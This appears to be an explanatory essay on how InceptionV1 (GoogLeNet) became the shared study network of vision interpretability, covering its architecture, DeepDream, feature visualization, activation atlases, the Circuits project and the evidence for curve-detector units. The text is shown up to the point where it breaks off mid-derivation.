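# InceptionV1 as the shared model organism of vision interpretability research

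## InceptionV1 and the basic tools for reading it

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. A team from Google and two American universities built it for a 2014 competition, which it won. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its design. More accurate classifiers soon followed, but researchers who study how such networks work inside kept using InceptionV1 for years, and they developed several of their main methods on it between about 2015 and 2021. Much of what people believe about the inside of vision networks therefore comes from studying this one network, which may not be typical.

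### The task and the network

The competition used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and the programs then had to label new images. Some categories are hard even for people to tell apart, such as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which Szegedy and colleagues print side by side. Roughly a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, which is why dogs come up so often in descriptions of this network.

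The organizers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among a program's five best guesses. The 2014 winner had an error of 6.67%, compared with 16.4% for the 2012 winner. The team achieved this by averaging the answers of seven separately trained versions of the network over 144 crops of each image. One version with one crop had an error of 10.07%, which is the more relevant figure for interpretability researchers because they study a single trained network.

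The network takes an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Most of its layers are convolutions, which apply filters. A filter is a small block of weights, for example 7 pixels wide and 7 high. At each position in the grid, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, using the same weights everywhere. The results form a new grid, called a channel, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and the next layer's filters run over all 64 at once.

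After each convolution comes a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. If $a_i$ is channel $i$ of one layer, then channel $j$ of the next is

$$a_j(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v} w_{ij}(u,v)\,a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where the $w_{ij}(u,v)$ are the filter's weights and $b_j$ is a constant. Training sets both. Without the ReLU, any stack of convolutions would collapse into a single larger convolution, and extra layers would add nothing.

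Researchers in this field usually use "unit" to mean a channel, and many call the same thing a "neuron". A unit applies the same weights across the whole image, so one that responds to a certain curve will respond to it wherever it appears.

InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutions, followed by nine Inception blocks, which are more elaborate. The table takes its names from Lucid, a software library for visualizing the network, and its sizes from the 2014 paper.

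| Layer | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

The grid shrinks mainly through max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a final layer turns the resulting 1,024 numbers into a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

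The first five layers have 1,056 units in total. Circuits, a series of articles begun in March 2020 by researchers who were mostly at OpenAI at the time, calls these layers "early vision".

### Inside one block

The block mixed3b is a good one to look at closely, because some of the best-studied units sit in it. It receives the 256 channels of mixed3a and passes them down four parallel paths, or branches:

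- a 1×1 convolution, which combines channels at a single position without looking at the neighbours, and gives 128 channels;
- a 1×1 convolution down to 128 channels, then a 3×3 convolution that gives 192;
- a 1×1 convolution down to 32 channels, then a 5×5 convolution that gives 96;
- max pooling, then a 1×1 convolution that gives 64.

The block then stacks the four outputs into one layer of 480 channels. Szegedy and colleagues wanted each layer to handle patterns at several scales, so that the next layer could draw on all of them together.

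The narrow 1×1 step before the larger filters is a bottleneck, meant to reduce the number of weights. Ninety-six 5×5 filters applied directly to 256 channels would need 256 × 96 × 25 = 614,400 weights. Reducing the input to 32 channels first lowers the total to 8,192 + 76,800 = 84,992, about a seventh as many.

This saving has a cost for anyone who wants to read the weights, since no single weight now connects a unit in mixed3a to a 5×5 unit in mixed3b. The opening article of the Circuits series, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*, gets round the problem by multiplying the two steps together. If $p_{ik}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $q_{kj}(u,v)$ the 5×5 filter from there to output channel $j$, the combined weight is

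$$W_{ij}(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{32}p_{ik}\,q_{kj}(u,v)$$

That gives one 5×5 grid of numbers for each pair of units, which a person can look at and interpret. The grid is an approximation because, as Olah and colleagues point out, the multiplication leaves out the ReLU between the two steps.

### How large it is

InceptionV1 is small by later standards. It has about 6.8 million parameters (the numbers learned in training), a twelfth as many as the 2012 winner. Its designers deliberately limited its computation to 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image.

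Sources disagree on the number of units in InceptionV1. Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits articles, gives "around 10,000 unique neurons", while *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives roughly seven thousand units. Neither explains its count. The channels in the table above add up to 5,808, and including the bottleneck channels brings the total to 7,280, which fits the lower figure. The higher figure may also include the 2,304 internal units of two small side classifiers that the designers attached during training and discarded afterwards, which would make 9,584 in all. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and the later chapters don't depend on it.

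### Feature visualization and dataset examples

Knowing a unit's weights does not immediately reveal what it responds to, particularly in later layers, where the inputs are themselves hard to describe. Feature visualization approaches the matter from the other end: it constructs an image that activates the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave the account of the method that later work mostly follows. As an optimization problem it looks like this:

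$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[a(t(x))\big]-\lambda R(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $a$ is the activation of the chosen unit over all positions, $t$ is a small random shift, rotation or change of size, $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Starting from random noise, a computer calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the activation, then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it. It repeats this many times without changing the network's weights.

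Maximizing the activation alone does not work, because the image fills with fine-grained, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not claim to fully understand why these patterns form, but they suspect the patterns are partly caused by pooling and by convolutions that skip positions.

One remedy is the penalty $R$, which may, for example, penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to transform the image randomly. If the image must still activate the unit after a random shift of several pixels, optimisation no longer favours a pattern that works only in perfect alignment. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their own pictures using random transformations and a way of encoding the image that slows the growth of fine detail. Each picture took 2,560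 steps. At every step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Lucid's tutorial shows how much transforming the image during optimization changes the result for one unit, number 476 in mixed4a. After 512 steps, the optimization reached a score of 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with a small shift, and 1,196 with a full set of shifts, rotations and rescalings. The full set produced an image a person can make sense of, but it scored about half as high as the noisy image produced without transformations. A feature visualization is therefore an image that activates a unit strongly under constraints somebody chose, and different constraints produce different images.

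The older way to learn what a unit responds to is to run many real photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, called dataset examples. They need no tuning and are always realistic, but they cannot separate a cause from what usually appears with it. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit may be responding to the dogs or to the grass. An optimized image is less ambiguous because everything in it was added to raise the unit's activation.

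Optimization has the opposite weakness. It tends to produce one extreme image, although a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. For example, the basic visualization of unit 143 in mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit was responding to fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than alone, so researchers usually show them side by side. Photographs that activate a unit only moderately are also useful, since a description that fits the top ten images may fail on the next thousand.

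### The vocabulary of circuits

Olah and colleagues built their programme on a handful of terms, and most later work on InceptionV1 uses them.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In the simplest case, a single unit represents it. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of unit activations, $f=\sum_i c_i a_i$, with fixed weights $c_i$. Layers often contain families of features that detect variants of the same thing. In the curve detector family of mixed3b, each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own orientation, and together the units cover all 360 degrees.

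A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, the weights from an earlier, simpler curve detector to a mixed3b curve detector of similar orientation are positive along the curve and small or negative elsewhere. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places.

Some units, called polysemantic, are hard to describe this way because they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 in mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic units are a serious obstacle to reading circuits because the ambiguity multiplies. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

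Olah and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. They found a unit in mixed4c that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over units that mainly respond to dogs. This can work because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can tell the two apart. If this explanation is right, looking at units one by one will miss some features. Later researchers have tried to recover them with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features.

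Universality is the claim that analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues said it was speculative, but the wider value of the InceptionV1 work depends on it more than on any other claim.

### What biologists mean by a model organism

Biology has long experience of studying a few species closely and drawing conclusions about many. A model organism, as Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, define it, is a non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that what they learn will apply to other organisms, humans especially. The fruit fly, the mouse and the nematode worm *C. elegans* are familiar cases. (In AI safety the phrase has a second sense, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.)

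In *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011), Ankeny and Leonelli argue that researchers choose species such as the fly primarily to get results that generalize, although biologists also learn a great deal about the fly itself and may well find it interesting for its own sake. They distinguish the representational target, which is the phenomenon under study, from the representational scope, which is the range of organisms to which the findings are supposed to extend. When a physiologist uses a frog to study breathing in mammals, respiration is the target and mammals are the scope. The distinction also applies well to networks. A study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 has a clear target, but its scope might be this one network, all image classifiers, or even animal vision, and each broader scope requires more evidence.

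Ankeny and Leonelli reserve the term "model organism" for species with a standardized strain, which laboratories can reproduce with little variation, and a community that shares materials and data through stock centres and common databases. Its researchers must also aim to understand the whole organism. Most laboratory animals don't meet these criteria. InceptionV1 has rough equivalents of all of them. Lucid loads the same trained weights for everyone who requests the network by name, and Distill ran the Circuits project through an open chat channel, with the stated aim of going through the model neuron by neuron.

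In biology, findings from a model organism sometimes fail to generalize to other species. Both *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are highly specialized animals, and many of their genes differ considerably from the mammalian genes they are supposed to stand in for. Ankeny and Leonelli therefore hold that any extension from one species to others needs its own empirical support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie instead view a laboratory organism as a specimen from a larger population and hold that background knowledge, such as how closely two species are related, justifies the inference.

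On either view, biologists can appeal to common descent, but two image classifiers trained from scratch have no common ancestor. They may share a dataset, a task and a broadly similar design, and researchers have to experiment on other networks to find out whether that is enough to produce the same features.

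## How InceptionV1 became the standard network, 2015 to 2021

InceptionV1 became the standard network for vision interpretability without anyone setting out to choose one. An engineer at Google used it for an experiment in 2015, the resulting pictures became famous, and a small, overlapping group of researchers kept building on that work for six years. They gave a reason for their choice in 2018, after using the network for nearly three years. There is less evidence for other possible reasons.

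### DeepDream

InceptionV1 won the 2014 ImageNet competition, which made it one of the best image classifiers available to study. The following spring, Alexander Mordvintsev was a software engineer in Google's Zurich office, on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. He studied neural networks on the side, since Google let its engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, he woke in the night of 18 May 2015 with an idea and wrote the program at once. Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he had wanted to add detail to a photograph to raise its resolution, and that the network added detail he hadn't expected. One of the early pictures in Bailey's article is dated 16 May, so the story may be slightly off. Neither account explains why he chose InceptionV1.

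The method runs a photograph through the network as far as a chosen layer, and then alters the photograph so that whatever is already active in that layer becomes more active. If $x$ is the image and $a_i(p)$ the activation of unit $i$ at position $p$, the quantity to increase and its gradient are

$$L(x)=\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_p a_i(p)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\sum_i\sum_p a_i(p)\,\frac{\partial a_i(p)}{\partial x}$$

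Each unit influences the pixels through the gradient in proportion to its activation, so faint resemblances in the image grow over repeated steps. If a cloud weakly activates a unit that responds to birds, the first step makes the cloud slightly more like a bird, which activates the unit more strongly and increases its influence on the next step. After many steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky. In feature visualization of a single unit, by contrast, the researcher chooses in advance which unit to activate.

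Google published the results on 18 June 2015 in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which named the technique after the network's architecture. Chris Olah, who later led the Circuits project, was an intern at the time. Amplifying an early layer produced strokes and ornament, while amplifying a late layer produced whole animals. *Inceptionism* also presented the technique as a way to check what a network had learned. When the team optimized an image for "dumbbell" in one of their networks, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without an arm. Some of the pictures came from a network with the same architecture trained on Places, an MIT collection of scene photographs, and were full of buildings.

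Two weeks later the same three authors released their code. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explained in *DeepDream* that it ran on Caffe, a free deep-learning framework, and that users could plug in other trained networks. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, loads InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and suggests trying other models from Caffe's public collection. Anyone who ran it unchanged was therefore using InceptionV1. Some people did switch networks. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that compiling Caffe had been painful, and that he later trained his own network on album covers to get away from the dogs.

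### From pictures to explanations

In 2016 Mordvintsev made galleries of unit images for both VGG16 and InceptionV1, but the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, which he co-wrote, used InceptionV1 throughout. Its main change from DeepDream was to study units one at a time. Ludwig Schubert, one of its three authors, made an appendix with an image for every unit from mixed3a to mixed5b, and the authors informally labeled a few, such as "billiard balls" and "fluffy rope" in mixed4b. Google's announcement of the article called the network "a strong vision model" and gave no other reason for using it.

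An image of what a unit detects leaves open whether the unit affected the network's answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to the score $s_c$ for a category $c$. They used a simple linear estimate:

$$\text{contribution of unit } i \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_i}$$

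"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" attached an image to each unit, so a reader could see that a unit for floppy ears was active on a photograph of a dog and had raised the score for "Labrador retriever". The paper also grouped units that tended to be active together, because hundreds of separate channels were too many for a person to take in. InceptionV1's max pooling complicated this work by filling the gradients with noise and checkerboard patterns, so the paper used a smoother version of the pooling step to calculate some of the contributions.

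This article also states that the authors used InceptionV1 "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful". They were still investigating why, and hoped the answer would help people design interpretable networks. In support, they pointed to their 2017 work, in which many units had seemed meaningful and others had turned out to be polysemantic. That work is evidence that many of InceptionV1's units are meaningful, but it can't show that they are *unusually* so because it didn't compare InceptionV1 with other networks. The authors probably based the word on their impressions of other networks they had tried.

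Lucid came out on the same day, 6 March 2018. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of it. In a Google post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) described it as building on DeepDream. Lucid came with notebooks that ran in a web browser and required no installation, which removed the obstacle Klingemann had faced. Its introductory tutorial begins by loading InceptionV1 and visualizing one of its units. Lucid could also load other networks. A full set of unit images already existed for InceptionV1, but anyone who wanted the 2018 interfaces for another network first had to make such a set, which took a few hours on a graphics processor.

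### Activation atlases

Units rarely act alone, so a catalogue of units gives a poor idea of what a layer usually represents. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to map the common combinations of units. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position in each photograph. For mixed4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers. A dimensionality-reduction algorithm then placed the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell, and optimized an image to match each average.

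For that last step they changed the usual objective. If $v$ is the average for a cell and $h$ the activations that the image produces, they maximized

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}=(h\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$. The cosine penalizes an image that activates the right units strongly but many others too.

The atlas of mixed4c has a region of animal heads that gradually changes to fur, then legs, bare ground, and finally beaches and water. Some concepts merge in later layers. Sand and water are in separate places in mixed4c, where both contribute to the category "sandbar", but a single cell combines them in mixed5b.

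Carter and colleagues also used atlases to predict the network's mistakes. When they compared the activations that favour "grey whale" with those that favour "great white shark", they noticed that one on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same detector for the stitching as for a shark's teeth and the pink inside of its mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to great white shark. They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. About two in five images switched to the intended category, rising to about one in two when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. This is stronger evidence than an appealing picture, because people had worked out the patches from the atlas and the network might not have responded to them. Carter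 and colleagues acknowledge that special-purpose attacks work far more reliably, and they tested their patches on only one model.

The atlas was much less useful for comparing networks. According to Carter and colleagues, it is hard to learn anything from comparing the maps of even two slightly different models. Even within one network, similar features land in unrelated places on the maps of two layers. The atlas therefore offered little help in determining whether InceptionV1 was typical.

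### Circuits and Microscope

By March 2020 Olah, Schubert and several others were at OpenAI, where they continued to use InceptionV1. The organizers of the Circuits project thought it was small enough for a group to study unit by unit.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 conference talk, Olah reported that the team felt it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. The project's chat channel had more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active. Olah then proposed the challenge of understanding one neural network completely, and called InceptionV1 the "obvious target given our investment". Unlike the argument made in 2018, this one would hold even if InceptionV1's units were no more meaningful than those of other networks.

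In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with images of every significant layer and unit in eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). OpenAI called these networks "model organisms", by analogy with biology. Every unit had its own web address. If a researcher claimed that InceptionV1 builds the car unit in mixed4c (number 447) from a wheel detector (373) and a window detector (237) in mixed4b, a sceptical reader could look at all three in seconds instead of taking minutes to generate the pictures. Visualizing a whole set of networks could take hundreds of hours of processor time, and OpenAI had done it once so that others would not have to.

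Permanent addresses also made clear which network people were discussing. OpenAI joked that there were five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation, and the confusion was real. The 2015 notebook used Caffe and the 2017 article used TensorFlow, so the same unit number may not refer to the same unit in both. Copying a single version can also introduce errors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a port to a third framework, PyTorch, that slightly altered a normalization step that rescales activations. The change significantly affected the network's behaviour and had to be corrected before the results could be compared with those of the Circuits articles.

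Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) describes the benefits of studying a shared network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in one animal soon loses access to it, and colleagues elsewhere can never record from it. By contrast, Olah and his collaborators all knew unit 447 of the "canonical InceptionV1" as a car detector, and he could sometimes recognize by eye which units a colleague had used in an artwork. He described thousands of such units as "footholds" that made it easier to explore the rest of the network.

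### Why this network and not another

The statement of 2018 can explain why researchers stayed with InceptionV1. It does much less to explain why they started, since Mordvintsev adopted the network before anyone had looked at its units in such detail. The value of accumulated work has good documentation as well, both in Olah's remark about investment and in the credits of the articles themselves. Each project drew on the ones before it:

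| Work | What it took from earlier work |
|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | Mordvintsev's code, and the random shifts introduced with DeepDream |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) | the 2017 method for visualizing units, and interface demonstrations Mordvintsev made in 2015 |
| Activation atlases (2019) | the 2017 image transformations, and the 2018 methods for visualizing activations and estimating contributions |
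| Circuits (2020) | feature visualizations, which served as memorable names for units |
| OpenAI Microscope (2020) | Lucid, which produced all its images |

Researchers could in principle have used most of this material, including the code and methods, with another network. But the labels were specific to InceptionV1, so each labelled unit added to the work they would have to redo if they switched.

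The practical reasons for choosing InceptionV1 are mostly inferred. The network came largely from Google, as did the people who did this work up to 2019. Trained weights were also easy to get. The version used in *TensorFlow Tutorial #14*, a third-party guide to DeepDream, is a 50 MB download. These facts made InceptionV1 convenient, but nobody in the group is on record as having chosen it for those reasons. Convenience alone can't have decided the choice, because Caffe users could download several other networks just as freely.

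AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, was the natural alternative to InceptionV1 in 2015, and researchers had already done much of the early visualization work on it and its close relatives. But it was much less accurate than newer networks, so groups that wanted to understand accurate image classifiers had an obvious reason to choose a newer one.

It is harder to explain why researchers passed over VGG. It came second in 2014 with a top-5 error of 7.32%, nearly as accurate as the winner, according to the reading notes *Inception / GoogLeNet*. Its design is a single stack of 3×3 convolutions without branches or bottlenecks, and its weights connect neighbouring layers directly, which should make them easier to read. VGG16 also has fewer units, with 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers against 5,808 in the main layers of InceptionV1. But it has about 138 million parameters, some twenty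 times as many as InceptionV1, and needs about ten times as much computation per image. That difference matters when there are thousands of units to visualize and each picture takes thousands of optimization steps. The extra computation is therefore a plausible reason for passing over VGG, as is an impression that its units were harder to understand.

ResNet, which won the 2015 ImageNet competition, came out that December, six months after *Inceptionism* and too late for DeepDream. By 2017 it was readily available and more accurate than InceptionV1, and a group choosing afresh might well have used it. The group didn't explain in its articles why it used InceptionV1, but the simplest explanation is that it already had working code and a set of pictures for that network. ResNet's design may also have made it less appealing to study layer by layer, because it adds each block's input to its output,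 which mixes information from many earlier layers in the same channels.

Mordvintsev's own choice of network fits that explanation. More than three years after DeepDream, he told Bailey that he had gone back to the same network and found "a beautiful universe of patterns" by being more selective about what he amplified.

### The end of the programme

The Circuits series had grown to nine articles by the spring of 2021, but the researchers were already turning to other models. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 to help start Anthropic, a company focused on large models and their safety. In March 2021 he and his former OpenAI colleagues published a study of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and found units that responded both to an object and to its written name.

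In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit he thought anyone had understood really carefully contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic about extending the method to larger networks, partly because he expected recurring patterns to make them simpler than they looked, and he saw the small circuits as a foundation to build on.

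Distill, the journal that had published nearly all the main work on InceptionV1, went on hiatus in July 2021. Its editors gave burnout among the volunteers who ran it as one of the reasons. That December, researchers at Anthropic, including Olah, began the Transformer Circuits Thread, a new series of articles on transformers, the type of network behind language models.

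## The case for studying one network in depth

Researchers stayed with InceptionV1 partly for convenience, but the people who ran the Circuits project also thought that studying one network closely was good science. Most interpretability research in 2020 looked for a simple explanation of how a whole network behaves. Olah and colleagues proposed starting instead with single units and even single weights, and spending thousands of hours tracing them if necessary.

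### Small claims that others can check

Olah and colleagues complained that researchers in the field did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result. This reminded them of how the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had described fields that lack a shared framework. Some researchers wanted to score interpretability methods on benchmarks, and others wanted to test them on the people who would use them. Either test can show that a method is useful without showing that it describes the network accurately. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, making factual claims about it that an experiment could prove wrong.

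Falsifiable claims about a whole network are hard to make. For example, "this network recognizes animals by their texture" is vague and almost certainly has exceptions. A claim about a few units and the weights between them can be precise enough to test and possibly disprove. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights, and for a very small circuit they can work out the answer mathematically.

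Olah and colleagues found, for example, that InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and units in a later layer respond to both. If this account is correct, damage to one pathway should mainly affect animals facing that way. Olah reported in his 2020 conference slides that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks did make the network misclassify animals facing right. The experiment could easily have contradicted the account, because a network that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would not be expected to fail on one direction in particular.

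The drawback is that each claim covers very little. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually combine many small claims to explain a network's overall behaviour, but Olah acknowledged in his slides that no one yet understood any non-trivial network.

### The comparison with cell biology

Olah and colleagues called their programme a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning". Microscopes existed for around fifty years before scientists made much use of them, and the turning point was Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery was qualitative, and it still changed biology. Olah and colleagues offered this example to reassure interpretability researchers who worried that their work looked unscientific. It is a fair reply to the charge that descriptive work can't be science, but a weaker reason to expect success,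 because descriptive programmes that led nowhere are less well known.

Olah and colleagues also took a lesson from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two have lasted, including the claim that cells are the basic unit of living things. The other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state strong claims even if some might prove wrong, and they made three of their own. The first two were that features are the basic unit of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits.

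The third claim was universality, which Olah and colleagues explained by comparison with biology. If every species had cells with completely different parts, biologists might study only the cells of a few important species rather than cells in general. If universality is true in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few networks that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". It is also possible that some lessons carry over between networks and others don't. Olah and colleagues concluded that how far universality holds determines which research makes sense, but that circuit research could survive without it.

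This argument defends circuit research in general better than it defends the choice of InceptionV1. An image classifier from 2014 is unlikely to be among the networks most important to society, so if nothing learned from it applied elsewhere, the facts about its units would be of little interest in themselves. Researchers could still reuse the methods they had developed on it, and they would have shown that a person can understand at least part of a trained network in detail.

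In 2020, studying one network in depth was useful partly because it could show that some units are meaningful, which many researchers doubted. Some thought that networks responded mainly to texture or to patterns people cannot see, and that researchers who found seemingly meaningful units had been misled. One well-documented counterexample from any network is enough to refute the strong form of this view.

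### Ten units that detect curves

The team chose ten curve-detecting units in mixed3b as its test case. Almost everyone accepted that the first layers of vision networks detect edges, while detectors for heads or cars were controversial. Curve detectors fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the units are close enough to the input for a person to trace every connection back to the pixels. The network was trained only to name the object in each photograph, so nothing directly rewarded it for detecting curves.

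Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. Four concern how the units respond to images, and three concern the weights.

| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images to activate each unit | The images reliably contain curves |
| Dataset examples | Sorted photographs by activation | Strong activations come with curves at the expected angle |
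| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, lines and corners | Curves near the preferred angle activate the units most |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs | As one unit stops responding, the next one starts |
| Construction | Read the weights from earlier units | The weights amount to a method for detecting curves |
| Use | Read the weights to later units | Later units use them to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
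| Handmade weights | Rebuilt the detectors from scratch | The copies respond much as the originals do |

Feature visualization is the natural place to start because it shows what causes a unit to fire. The optimized images contained curves even when the researchers rewarded variety, so probably no other stimulus excites the units as strongly. The images also contained unexpected short lines sticking out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. The researchers considered several explanations, including wheel spokes and the marks around clock faces, but did not settle on one.

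An image that activates a unit as strongly as possible shows little about how the unit ordinarily behaves, so the team studied responses to photographs. They focused on unit 379, which activates above zero in 11% of cases across the dataset. It responded most strongly to clear curves and weakly to curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Straight lines left it close to the threshold. Before the ReLU, the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred angle.

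To check this, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. He drew equal numbers from each range of activation and put them into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle, and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But strong activations are very rare, and when the team scaled his sample up to the whole dataset, most images labelled as curves produced little or no activation. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. Images that barely activate the unit are so common that even a few mistakes among them would outnumber the clear cases once scaled up.

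The team therefore weighted each activation by its size, on the grounds that a large activation influences later layers more than a small one. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$, and $q(a)$ the proportion of images at that activation that show a curve or an imperfect curve, the share due to curves is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da}$$

For unit 379 this came to 55%. The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activated the unit. To support this, it multiplied the activations in the previous layer by their weights to get each earlier unit's contribution, then made pictures of the result. Many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had also looked at so many curves that he was starting to see afterimages. This explanation is plausible, but it is the weakest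 part of the evidence because a person also had to judge those pictures.

Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem, since the researcher knows the exact angle and radius of each one. Simple drawings raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for dataset images. Changes in colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp corners activated the units less, and mostly when one side of the corner ran in the direction of the preferred curve. Rounding the corner into an arc increased the response. The units' curve detection is not robust, however, because barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

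The team tested whether the ten units form a family by gradually rotating photographs that activated one of them. Each unit's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred angle, and as it fell, the neighbouring unit's response rose. The units cover orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to two different angles help to fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later reported more detectors there.

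Together, these tests make it very likely that curves cause the units to activate and that each unit prefers its own angle. Other stimuli might also activate the units, but Olah and colleagues claim that any such stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect. They borrowed several of the methods from neuroscience and believed their evidence met that field's standards.

### How the network builds a curve detector

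The weights explain how the units do this. The construction takes five layers.

1. In conv2d0, many units are Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at a particular angle and position.
2. In conv2d1, units combine filters of similar angle, including pairs that are negatives of each other. The result responds to an edge regardless of which side is dark.
3. In conv2d2, 3×3 filters arrange these edges in space. About a quarter of the layer's units detect lines, and a few detect tiny curves.
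4. In mixed3a, lines and tiny curves combine into early curve detectors.
5. In mixed3b, early curve detectors and lines combine into the ten units described above.

The last step is the one Olah and colleagues examine most closely. The later unit adds up the responses of early curve detectors placed along the arc, each matching a smaller curve that touches the arc at that point. Let $e_\varphi$ be the early detector for curves at angle $\varphi$, and $W_{\varphi\theta}$ the 5×5 grid of weights from it to the later unit for angle $\theta$, with the bottleneck multiplied out. Ignoring other inputs, the later unit's value before the ReLU is

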